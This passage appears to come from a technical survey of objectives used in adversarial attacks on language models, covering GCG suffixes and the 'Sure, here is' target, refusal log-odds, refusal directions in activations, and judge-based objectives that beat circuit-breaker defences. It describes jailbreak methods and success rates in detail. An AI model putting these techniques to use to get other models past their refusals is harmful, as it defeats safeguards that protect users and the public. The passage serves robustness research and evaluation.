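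Asking the model for comparisons worked better. The attacker changes a random square of the picture and asks the model whether the new version is less likely than the old one to contain a dog. If the answer is yes, the attacker keeps the change, then repeats the process. In a test on an open model, whose raw scores could be used to check its answers, wrong answers led the attacker to keep a harmful change only when the two versions scored nearly the same. More often, wrong answers led the attacker to discard a useful change, which only slowed the search.

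They tested this on 57 pictures, with a budget of 32 grey levels and 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows four of the ten models. The attack in the last column starts from a transferred picture and improves it by comparisons.

| Model | Comparisons alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
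| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare pictures more accurately. The Qwen models fit this pattern, but the attack succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 3.7 (14.0%) than against the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 (45.6%). The test also used so few pictures that each one accounts for almost two percentage points.

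### What a failed attack can mean

Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the first picture even when Zhang and colleagues reversed the order, so its choices could not guide the search. Judged by comparisons alone, it would be the most robust of the ten models. A low success rate may mean the model is robust, but it may also come from a weak search or an objective that rewards the wrong inputs. The objective can also mislead when an attack succeeds. In a few of the successes that Carlini and colleagues counted, Vicuna wrote the toxic phrase and immediately took it back.

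For images, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows. The targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision fails this check, because its success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% when Zini and colleagues quadrupled the budget. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect search could not have done worse. The low success rate may therefore be due more to the search or the objective than to the model.

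Text has no such budget, although the number of tokens the attacker controls can serve a similar purpose. Planted solutions test the search more directly. If the search misses them, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but even if it finds them, it may still miss attacks that are rarer or of a different kind.

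## What happens when the attacker fixes the reply in advance?

An attacker who has no correct label to push a language model away from can choose a string of text and push towards it instead. The string takes the place of the target class in a targeted image attack. The attacker looks for a prompt that makes the string as probable as possible, so the objective is a sum with one term per token:

log p(target | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log p(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

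The attacker tries to lower the loss on the target, which is the negative sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the target is "Sure, here is", split into four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss is about 5.0, and the first token accounts for 4.6 of it, so the attacker can reduce the loss most by making the model more likely to start with "Sure".

In an image attack, a target class with a probability above 0.5 is always the classifier's answer, and that answer is all the attacker wants. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that any successful targeted attack on a classifier is also a successful untargeted one. Neither point applies to text unless the attacker wants exactly the chosen string. If the string is only the opening of a longer reply, a high probability determines only how the reply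 starts.

### From a set of texts to one phrase

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input. To find a trigger for a classifier, they lowered the average loss on the target class over many inputs. One three-word trigger reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

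A single target text didn't work for text generation, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written, and no single text can follow every input. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to produce racist text. Since nobody can list all such texts, they aimed for content similar to a set of examples. Thirty hand-written statements worked about as well as a collection of tweets. The thirty statements were a proxy objective, so to check whether the outputs were of the intended kind, Wallace and colleagues read 100 of them and found an explicitly racist statement in 63.

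Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the target to one phrase per request in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. They wanted a single suffix, text added after the user's request, that would make a chat model comply with many harmful requests. They considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but saw that this would treat one answer as the "ground truth" when the model might be more likely to produce many others, and that the answer would fit only one request.

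The researchers fixed only the beginning of the reply, which had to be "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. This is called the affirmative-response objective. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account by the same researchers, explains that the exact probability of an agreeing reply gives an attacker who has the model's weights a clear quantity to increase.

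Earlier attacks through images often needed to fix only the first token of the reply. With text, a prompt could make "Sure" more likely by cancelling the request and asking for a joke instead, so the target reply also restates the request.

The table gives attack success rates from Zou and colleagues for two open models. In the last two rows, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply with the request as a success.

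| Test | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes one exact harmful string | 88% | 57% |
| The model attempts a request, with a suffix made for that request | 99% | 56% |
| The model attempts a new request, with one suffix made for 25 others | 98% | 84% |

The Llama 2 figures are odd because a suffix made for one request did worse than a shared suffix, even though a search for a single request could also have found the shared one. However, the two rows may cover different requests.

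The suffixes also transferred to the commercial models of 2023. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Simply asking the model to start with the phrase worked on at most 13.1% of requests. In one run, transfer improved while the loss was falling steeply, then got worse as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting to the models used in the search.

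### Why an agreeing opening should carry the reply

Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began by agreeing would probably go on to give the harmful answer. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already suggested that this happens because models learn to predict text, and a refusal rarely follows an eager agreement in the text they learn from. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin with an agreeing sentence, it answered some harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", it no longer answered them.

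Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that starting replies with a few words of refusal gave a model with no safety training much of the safety of a trained one. Llama 2 7B Chat, the safety-trained version, began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they started the base model's replies with a refusing phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

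In one experiment, researchers gave safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer to continue. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. The safety-trained and base models differed most in the probabilities they assigned to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less on later tokens.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model is trained on its own replies, it soon learns to open with a refusal, so training rarely covers what it would write after a different opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

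These results make the affirmative-response objective reasonable, but they don't show that a phrase of agreement is enough to make a model comply. Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, which constrains the rest of the reply more than "Sure, here is" does.

### A likely phrase and a harmless reply

Tramèr and colleagues call an attacker's objective consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. They broke thirteen published defences and found that several of the original tests had used inconsistent objectives. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect search can end in a failed attack.

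The affirmative-response objective is not consistent. An unwanted reply can begin with the phrase or with something else, so its probability has two parts:

p(unwanted reply) = p(phrase) × p(unwanted reply | phrase) + p(unwanted reply with another opening)

The attacker measures only p(phrase), so a prompt doesn't score higher for making an unwanted continuation more likely after the phrase, or for producing unwanted replies that open differently.

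| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the phrase | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the phrase | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Probability of an unwanted reply | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted reply in ten tries | 18% | over 99% |

Prompt A does much better on the objective, although prompt B is twenty times as likely to produce an unwanted reply. Further searching may not help. With prompt A, at most 0.02 / 0.6, or 3.3%, of the replies that begin with the phrase are unwanted. If the attacker raised the probability of the phrase to 1 and the continuations stayed the same, at most 3.3% of replies would still be unwanted. With prompt B, at least 0.35 of the 0.4 probability of an unwanted reply comes from replies with other openings, which the objective does not count.

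Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report a real case much like prompt A. They attacked Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, and found a suffix that gave it an over 60% chance of beginning its reply with the target phrase. This was close to the best possible score on the attack's objective, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly, in a way they describe as almost mocking the attacker.

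Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found similar cases in *AdvPrefix*, where they ran 800 attacks with the affirmative-response objective on four open models and labelled the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more replies that were incomplete or didn't really answer the request, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Llama 2 still refused many requests directly. Gemma 2, a newer model, seldom did, and usually wrote the affirmative phrase and then gave a useless answer.

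To rule out a weak search as the cause, Zhu and colleagues wrote the phrase into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue. This guarantees that the phrase appears, as a perfect search would. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of the objective by keeping the search method and replacing only the score that guides it. When Geisler and colleagues switched to an objective based on a judge's rating of whole replies, the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate was 8% when the probability of the phrase guided the search and 59% when a score of the full reply did. Part of Geisler and colleagues' gain may come from using the same judge to guide the attack and to count its successes, but Wu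 and colleagues used separate models for these tasks and still found a large difference.

Success rates also depend on what researchers count as a success. With GCG and the affirmative-response objective, Zou and colleagues reported 56% for attacks on single requests to Llama 2, Geisler and colleagues reported 32%, and Zhu and colleagues reported about 10%. The studies used different requests and different standards for success, which ranged from any reasonable attempt to a complete and realistic answer.

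### An unnatural phrase that is easy to block

The attacker may also choose a phrase that the model would hardly ever write. Llama 3 rarely begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues changed the start of the target phrase from "Sure, here" to "Here", the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. Choosing openings to suit each model raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. Beyer and colleagues likewise describe the standard phrase as very different from what many modern models write, and therefore hard to elicit by changing the prompt.

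An unnatural target phrase makes the objective hard to satisfy. Inconsistency is a separate fault, where the search may satisfy the objective without giving the attacker anything useful. A better phrase can help with both if harmful answers tend to follow it, but the attacker still has to guess in advance how such an answer would begin.

Another problem is that developers can train a model against this phrase in particular because it is popular. Geisler and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues both expect defences to prioritise blocking it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this has already happened in newer models, which may have learned to avoid the phrase or to correct themselves after writing it. They take the jump from 16% to 70% as evidence that such training doesn't extend to all other openings. But the jump could also come from easier targets, so it does not prove that anyone trained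 against the phrase.

Testing a defence with only the standard phrase can make it look much stronger than it is, as tests of circuit breakers show. This defence retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected in this way. They succeeded 2% of the time with the affirmative-response objective, which targets the standard phrase, and 23% of the time with their judge-based objective. The judge-based rate rose to 50% when they tested only requests on which they had already broken the unprotected model and started the search from the replies they had obtained there. Fixed openings chosen for the model had a 14% success rate.

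A defence can also make the opening of a reply matter less. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the request at the start of its reply and then write an explicit decision that controls the rest of the reply. The training changes the model's probabilities most around that decision, not in the first few tokens. An attack that only makes the reply open with an agreeing phrase would therefore be less likely to work.

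### What still speaks for a fixed phrase

The affirmative-response objective remains useful because it is simple. One forward pass on the prompt and the phrase together gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient. The attacker doesn't need to generate or judge a reply. Two researchers with the same weights, prompt and phrase will get the same loss, apart from rounding. Schwinn and colleagues wanted this kind of exact measurement when they proposed scoring attacks by the probability of a reply chosen in advance.

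However, less computation per step does not always make an attack more efficient overall. On Llama 3 8B, the judge-based attacks of Geisler and colleagues outperformed ordinary GCG for most amounts of computing time, even though each of their steps took more computation.

The gradient of the phrase is still useful, though more for proposing changes to the prompt than for choosing among them. GCG uses its objective for both jobs, and Geisler and colleagues separated them. On Llama 3 8B, proposals based on the phrase worked well as long as the judge-based objective made the choice. Random proposals did worse, but they still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the judge-based objective chose among them. Geisler and colleagues also use the phrase as a starting example, because a safety-trained model produces almost no harmful replies to learn from at the beginning of an attack.

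An attack found with this objective is also as real as any other if someone checks the full reply. The inconsistency mainly undermines conclusions from failed attacks. If the attacker wants the exact string, as in the first row of the table from Zou and colleagues or in a test where a model has to keep a key secret, the probability of the string is the probability of success when replies are sampled. The objective is then consistent, and the string is much like a target class in image classification.

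## Can refusal and compliance serve as two classes?

A fixed phrase is only one of many ways a reply can begin. An attacker can cover the others by sorting all possible replies to a request into refusals, which decline it, and compliances, which fulfill it. The text generator then resembles an image classifier with two classes. The correct class is refusal for a clearly harmful request and compliance for a harmless one, so the attacker again has a label to push the model away from.

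### A score with two sides

Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the wordings of one meaning. The same sum works for a much broader group of replies, and comparing two such sums gives a single score:

refusal log-odds = log(total probability of all refusals) − log(total probability of all compliances)

If refusals have a total probability of 0.95 and compliances 0.05, the log-odds of refusal are 2.94. They are zero when the two groups are equally likely and negative when compliance is more likely. An attacker lowers the log-odds on a harmful request to make the model comply, or raises them on a harmless request to make it refuse.

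If every reply is either a refusal or compliance, never both, lower log-odds of refusal always mean a higher chance of compliance. The log-odds are then a consistent objective for an attacker who wants any compliant reply, unlike the probability of "Sure, here is".

Logarithms make changes easier to see when the model is almost certain to refuse. A fall in the probability of refusal from 0.9999 to 0.999 is less than 0.001, but it lowers the log-odds from 9.2 to 6.9. Carlini and Wagner preferred raw scores to probabilities on images for a similar reason. If every refusal began with one token and every compliance with another, the log-odds would equal the difference between those two tokens' raw scores.

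### Shortcuts for the sum

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so researchers use shortcuts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks only at the first token. The researchers noticed that each chat model starts its refusals with a few stock phrases, so they add up the probabilities of the tokens that open those phrases and compare the total with that of all other tokens. For the Gemma and Llama models, the only such token is "I", from "I cannot". For the Qwen models, the tokens are "I", from "I'm sorry", and "As", from "As an AI".

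On Gemma 2B, a small open model, this score separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used it to filter prompts and to compare settings quickly, but generated whole replies for their main results. The score's accuracy depends on how the model usually begins its replies, since "I" can also begin "I'd be glad to help". It also counts every reply with a different first token as compliance.

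*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of longer phrases. It multiplies the token probabilities within each phrase, then adds up the results. If one phrase is the beginning of another, the sum counts some replies twice. Some of the phrases can also open an honest answer, as "No," can when the question is whether the Earth is flat.

The sum can reveal a tendency that a single reply would not show. Lu and colleagues tracked it while training Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, though greedy decoding would probably still have given an ordinary answer.

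Both shortcuts can mislead an attacker in the same way the loss on "Paris." did. Suppose a model's replies to a harmful request have the following probabilities before and after two attacks.

| | No attack | Attack that changes the wording | Attack that weakens refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that begin with "I can't" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Other refusals | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Compliances | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
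| Log-odds of "I can't" against everything else | 1.39 | −2.20 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds of all refusals against all compliances | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.85 |

The shortcut ranks the wording change as the stronger attack, even though the wording change leaves the chance of compliance at 5% and the other attack raises it to 30%.

Some models rarely use a stock phrase when they refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on explanations of why a request is harmful, with the refusal statements removed. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous, without saying that it could not help. It complied with about 2% of the requests in a standard harmful set, the same rate as a version trained on full refusals. Scoring refusals by searching for "I can't" would probably give very different results for the two versions.

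### How well does "I can't" detect refusals?

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured how well one phrase works as a proxy for refusal. They gave 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to Llama 3.2 3B and labelled the full replies using a language model and human review. Llama refused 3,516 prompts. It failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly refused 1.2% of the harmless ones.

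Their shortcut is the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't", summed over two forms of the apostrophe. About 88% of the refusals begin with this phrase. But when they used its probability to tell refusals from compliances on a balanced sample, the AUROC was only 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that in nearly a quarter of the pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the answered prompt got the higher score.

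Coverage depends only on the refusals, whereas the AUROC also depends on how likely the phrase is on prompts where the model complies. Even so, an AUROC of 0.764 is surprisingly low for a phrase with 88% coverage, and the way the researchers computed the score may be part of the reason. They report an average probability of 63.1% for the phrase on harmful prompts, but elsewhere describe its log-probability as very low even on prompts that the model refuses. Their fitted cutoffs are near −28, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion.

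The score can also improve more than the refusal behaviour it stands for. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples and began every example refusal with "I can't provide this." to match their score. The average probability of that phrase on harmful prompts rose from 63.1% to 98.3%. On a smaller set of 100 harmful prompts, the share of replies that a judge model counted as refusals rose less, from 74% to 97%.

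### One direction or several?

Language models' internal activations give some support for treating refusal and compliance as two classes. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along this direction is a single number, much like the score of a two-class classifier.

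"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. The suffix reduced activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left them high. The attack thus resembled an image attack that lowers a classifier's score, although this evidence comes from one suffix and one model. The researchers caution that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or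 danger.

Later work found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradients instead of averages and found several that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture with positive weights controls refusal too.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between the directions for different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

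Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful test prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, for example from a moral objection to a brief statement of confusion. Erasing directions revealed larger differences. Without the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusal can therefore look like a single mechanism when researchers induce it, even though several mechanisms can produce it.

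A model's representation of harm is also partly separate from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that changing activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while changing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without altering the model's assessment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of just 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. An attacker may therefore lower the refusal score without making the model treat the request as harmless.

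In reasoning models, refusal also depends on the written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that changing the activations had less effect when the earlier reasoning stayed fixed, and that the reasoning independently influenced whether the model complied. The first token such a model writes belongs to its reasoning, so a first-token score has to use the first token after the reasoning ends.

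The format of a question can suppress refusal as well. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions, but almost never refused when the same questions came with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter. This was true even of questions that Llama 3.1 8B had refused in most of ten open-ended attempts.

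Questions that Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open-ended form, but under 0.04 as multiple choice. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers disabled ten of the internal components that most favoured the answer letters. This raised the probability of a refusal's first token from below 1% to about 5%. Measured by log-odds, the multiple-choice format is a very effective attack, but a single letter usually gives the user much less than a written explanation.

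### Replies between the two classes

Computing the log-odds requires classifying every reply as either a refusal or a compliance. Habibi and colleagues labelled their replies with nine finer categories, four for refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correction) and five for compliance (complete, disclaimer, hidden, incorrect and correction). A reply that corrects the request can therefore count as either. Complete and incorrect answers both count as compliance, though only a complete answer gives the user what they wanted.

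Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found that models often say they are refusing and then provide the answer, or say they will answer and then don't. They therefore classify a reply by what it provides. They also distinguish explicit refusals from implicit ones, where the reader has to infer that the model has declined. Some of these replies give substantial help with a safer task instead.

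In their main test, 16 models each received 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully with 17% and partially with 4%, and a safety filter blocked another 2% before any reply appeared. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the replies as full, partial or non-compliance, and agreed on all of them. On plain requests, then, few replies are partial compliance, and people can sort replies reliably.

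Attacks can produce many more borderline replies, such as the useless answers Zhu and colleagues got from Gemma 2 after it agreed to help. Counting such a reply as compliance overstates the attack's success, but the model never declined, so the reply isn't a refusal either.

Intermediate replies are also common when the request is borderline. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to use misleading rhetoric, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject, in response to claims. Two judge models scored 23,990 replies. A soft refusal uses the requested rhetoric but adds disclaimers that undercut it. Labelled compliance uses the rhetoric and names it, and clean compliance uses it without naming it or adding such disclaimers. A reply can be both soft and labelled, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

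| Model | Refusal | Soft refusal | Labelled compliance | Clean compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused slightly less often than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 produced clean compliance more than 40 times as often. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused equally often, though Grok labelled its rhetoric considerably more often.

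The judges agreed closely on outright refusals, with a score of 0.97 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on soft refusals was only 0.45, partly because soft refusals were rare. No human checked the labels, so the rates for the intermediate categories are less certain. Kanke leaves open whether naming a trick makes it less persuasive.

Refusal depended far more on the context of the request than on the claim under discussion. Average refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points across the 80 claims. When asked directly for a named trick, GPT-5.5 refused every request that mentioned a political campaign, but none that asked for examples to teach debating students. In the teaching context, each of the four models refused at most 0.6% of the time, and between 89% and 99% of their replies named the trick.

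A two-class score would record this as a complete collapse of refusal, but the new context also changes the request. Labelled examples of bad arguments are ordinary teaching material, so compliance may now be the right answer. Attacks on translation raise the same problem when they change the meaning of the source sentence.

Even a short request can be hard to classify. Lu and colleagues use a question about "terminating people I don't like" as an example of a toxic prompt, but a manager who wants to dismiss staff could ask the same question. Treating refusal and compliance as two classes gives a known right answer only when people already agree on whether the model should help.

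### Why non-refusal is not the same as harm

A model can comply with a harmful request without writing anything harmful. It may misunderstand the question, produce nonsense or give advice that would not work. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored each reply twice, once for stock refusal phrases and once with a separate model that looks for harmful content. The chance of a harmful reply has two parts:

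p(harmful reply) = p(compliance) × p(harmful | compliance) + p(refusal) × p(harmful | refusal)

If refusals never contain harmful material, every harmful reply is a compliant one, so the chance of a harmful reply can't exceed the chance of compliance. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time then gives a harmful reply at most 1% of the time. But if it complies 40% of the time, the chance of a harmful reply could be anywhere from zero to 40%. A high refusal rate is therefore stronger evidence of safety on that request than a low refusal rate is of danger.

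This limit holds only if researchers judge the whole reply. A reply that begins with "I can't" and then provides the answer would count as a refusal under any of the shortcuts, and p(harmful | refusal) would no longer be zero. The limit also applies only to the exact prompt. Habibi and colleagues warn that a model may refuse every harmful prompt in a test but comply with a rephrased version, and that a model that complies may include suitable warnings.

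Once refusals become rare, the log-odds are a poor guide for an attacker, because a reply can avoid refusal without being harmful. A prompt that cancels the harmful request and asks for a joke scores very well, since the log-odds don't measure whether the reply answers the original request. An attacker who wants a harmful reply still needs a person or a judge model to check what the model wrote.

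### Mistakes with no refusal side

Many errors in generated text do not involve refusal. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "Lyon" both count as compliance. An attack that only moves probability from "Paris" to "Lyon" would not change the refusal log-odds.

A score for refusal also could not have separated correct computer programs from the faulty ones that Yu and colleagues exposed with stronger tests, because both kinds were attempts to do what the user asked.

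Refusal and compliance can serve as two classes for bias only when the request itself asks for something biased. Habibi and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts that most strongly activated an internal feature linked to characterising religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of them, compared with a baseline of 42.9%, and a refusal score can measure such a gap. But if a manager asks for reference letters for two equally good employees, and the model writes a warmer letter for one because of the employee's name, it has complied both times. Each letter may look acceptable by itself, so the bias appears only when someone compares them.

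An attacker who wants a wrong fact, a biased letter or a faulty program must therefore compare the reply with something else, such as a correct answer or the model's reply to the unaltered prompt.

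## Can the model's own response stand in for the label?

The model's reply to the unaltered prompt is easier to get than a correct answer, because anyone who can run the model can record it. An attacker can then look for a changed prompt that makes the recorded reply unlikely. This works for requests for poems as well as factual questions, and nobody has to decide what counts as a refusal.

Image attackers do much the same when they replace the true label with the classifier's own prediction, called a virtual label. But a recorded reply is much narrower than a predicted class, because it is only one of many possible wordings.

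### Two ways to score the change

The simpler score is the loss on the recorded reply:

own-response loss = −log p(recorded reply | altered prompt)

Using the model's own response as the label comes from image attacks on the predicted class, such as DeepFool. The attacker keeps only the model's answer and ignores how likely the alternatives were.

The other score keeps the alternatives. At each position in the reply, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the KL divergence compares the whole list before and after the attack:

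divergence along the reply = KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + … + KL at the last token

To compute the term for token 5, the attacker runs the model on the first four recorded tokens twice, once after the original prompt and once after the altered one. The term is the KL divergence between the two lists of probabilities for token 5. Miyato and colleagues used the same objective in virtual adversarial training, but applied it once per image instead of once per token. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still lists their method as a way to make language models more robust.

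If the attacker records many replies sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the averages of both scores, the rise in the loss and the divergence along the reply, approach the KL divergence between the two full response distributions. The attacker can therefore estimate that divergence without listing every possible reply. A single sampled reply gives a noisy estimate, and the result doesn't hold if the attacker records only the greedy reply.

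As with images, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the unaltered input. Every word swap therefore has an estimated gain of zero, so the attacker can't use the gradient to shortlist swaps until the input has been changed. An attack that adds text to the prompt has already changed the input when its search begins. The own-response loss normally has a nonzero gradient even at the unaltered input.

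*Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (2024) also aims to maximise the KL divergence between the outputs on clean and altered text. To compute the divergence, it assumes that replies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the prompt's embedding. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal spread depends only on the distance between their centres, so under this assumption the attacker learns how far the prompt's embedding has moved but not how the replies have changed.

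### Long replies

Suppose the recorded reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. An altered prompt cuts the first token's probability to 0.01 and leaves the other 19 unchanged. The total loss rises by log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, but the average per token rises by only 0.22. In a 200-token reply, the same change would raise the average by 0.02.

The table compares this attack with one that lowers every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.85. The KL column assumes that the other tokens at each position keep their relative probabilities.

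| Attack | Reply length | Rise in total loss | Rise per token | Total KL along the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token falls to 0.01 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 3.8 |
| First token falls to 0.01 | 200 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| Every token falls to 0.85 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Every token falls to 0.85 | 200 | 11.4 | 0.06 | 2.2 |

For the 200-token reply, both the total and the average loss rank the small, even drop as much the stronger attack. But under greedy decoding the small drop doesn't change the reply, because every recorded token is still the most probable one. When the model samples, the other attack changes the opening of the reply 99% of the time. The KL divergence ranks the two attacks correctly at this length because it grows slowly for small changes, but beyond about 350 tokens it also ranks the small, even drop as stronger.

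Dividing the score by length makes short and long replies comparable but dilutes a change that happens in one place, while not dividing lets many negligible changes add up. Neither choice fixes the underlying problem, which is that each later token is scored given the recorded opening, even when the first token has become unlikely and users will rarely see that opening.

This matters most for refusals. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the rest of a refusal follows from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. An average over a long refusal therefore gives most of its weight to tokens that carry little information about whether the model will refuse.

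An attacker could score only the opening of the response, but in "The capital of France is Paris" the word that matters comes last. No fixed weighting of positions suits both replies like this one and replies where the opening matters most.

### Wording, meaning or correctness?

The recorded reply may become less probable only because the model now words the same answer differently, such as "It is Paris." instead of "Paris." If the recorded reply was wrong, the drop may even reflect a correction.

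Cheng and colleagues faced the problem of wording when they attacked translation systems. They could have counted any difference from the system's original output as a success. They left this attack out because their method would easily succeed every time, perhaps by changing only "the" or "a". Instead, they required a different word at every position.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe in *Surface Form Competition* how different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. If a multiple-choice question offers "computer" as an answer, a model may put much of its probability on "PC", which isn't an option, and "computer" may then lose to a wrong answer. They correct for this by comparing each option's probability with its probability in that kind of task regardless of the specific question. This helps when there are a few short options, but a recorded paragraph has far too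 many alternative wordings with the same meaning.

A low own-response loss does show that the model will probably keep its meaning after an attack, because a meaning is at least as probable as any one of its wordings. If the recorded reply still has a probability of 0.9, the model will give a reply with a different meaning at most 10% of the time. A high loss is inconclusive, because other wordings of the same meaning may have gained the probability that the recorded one lost. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) derives a similar one-sided rule for multiple-choice questions. If the total probability of strings outside the options is less than the gap between the top two options, competition from other wordings can't have changed the model's choice.

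The guarantee is useless for long replies. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of less than one in a billion, even without an attack.

### How much do harmless changes move the score?

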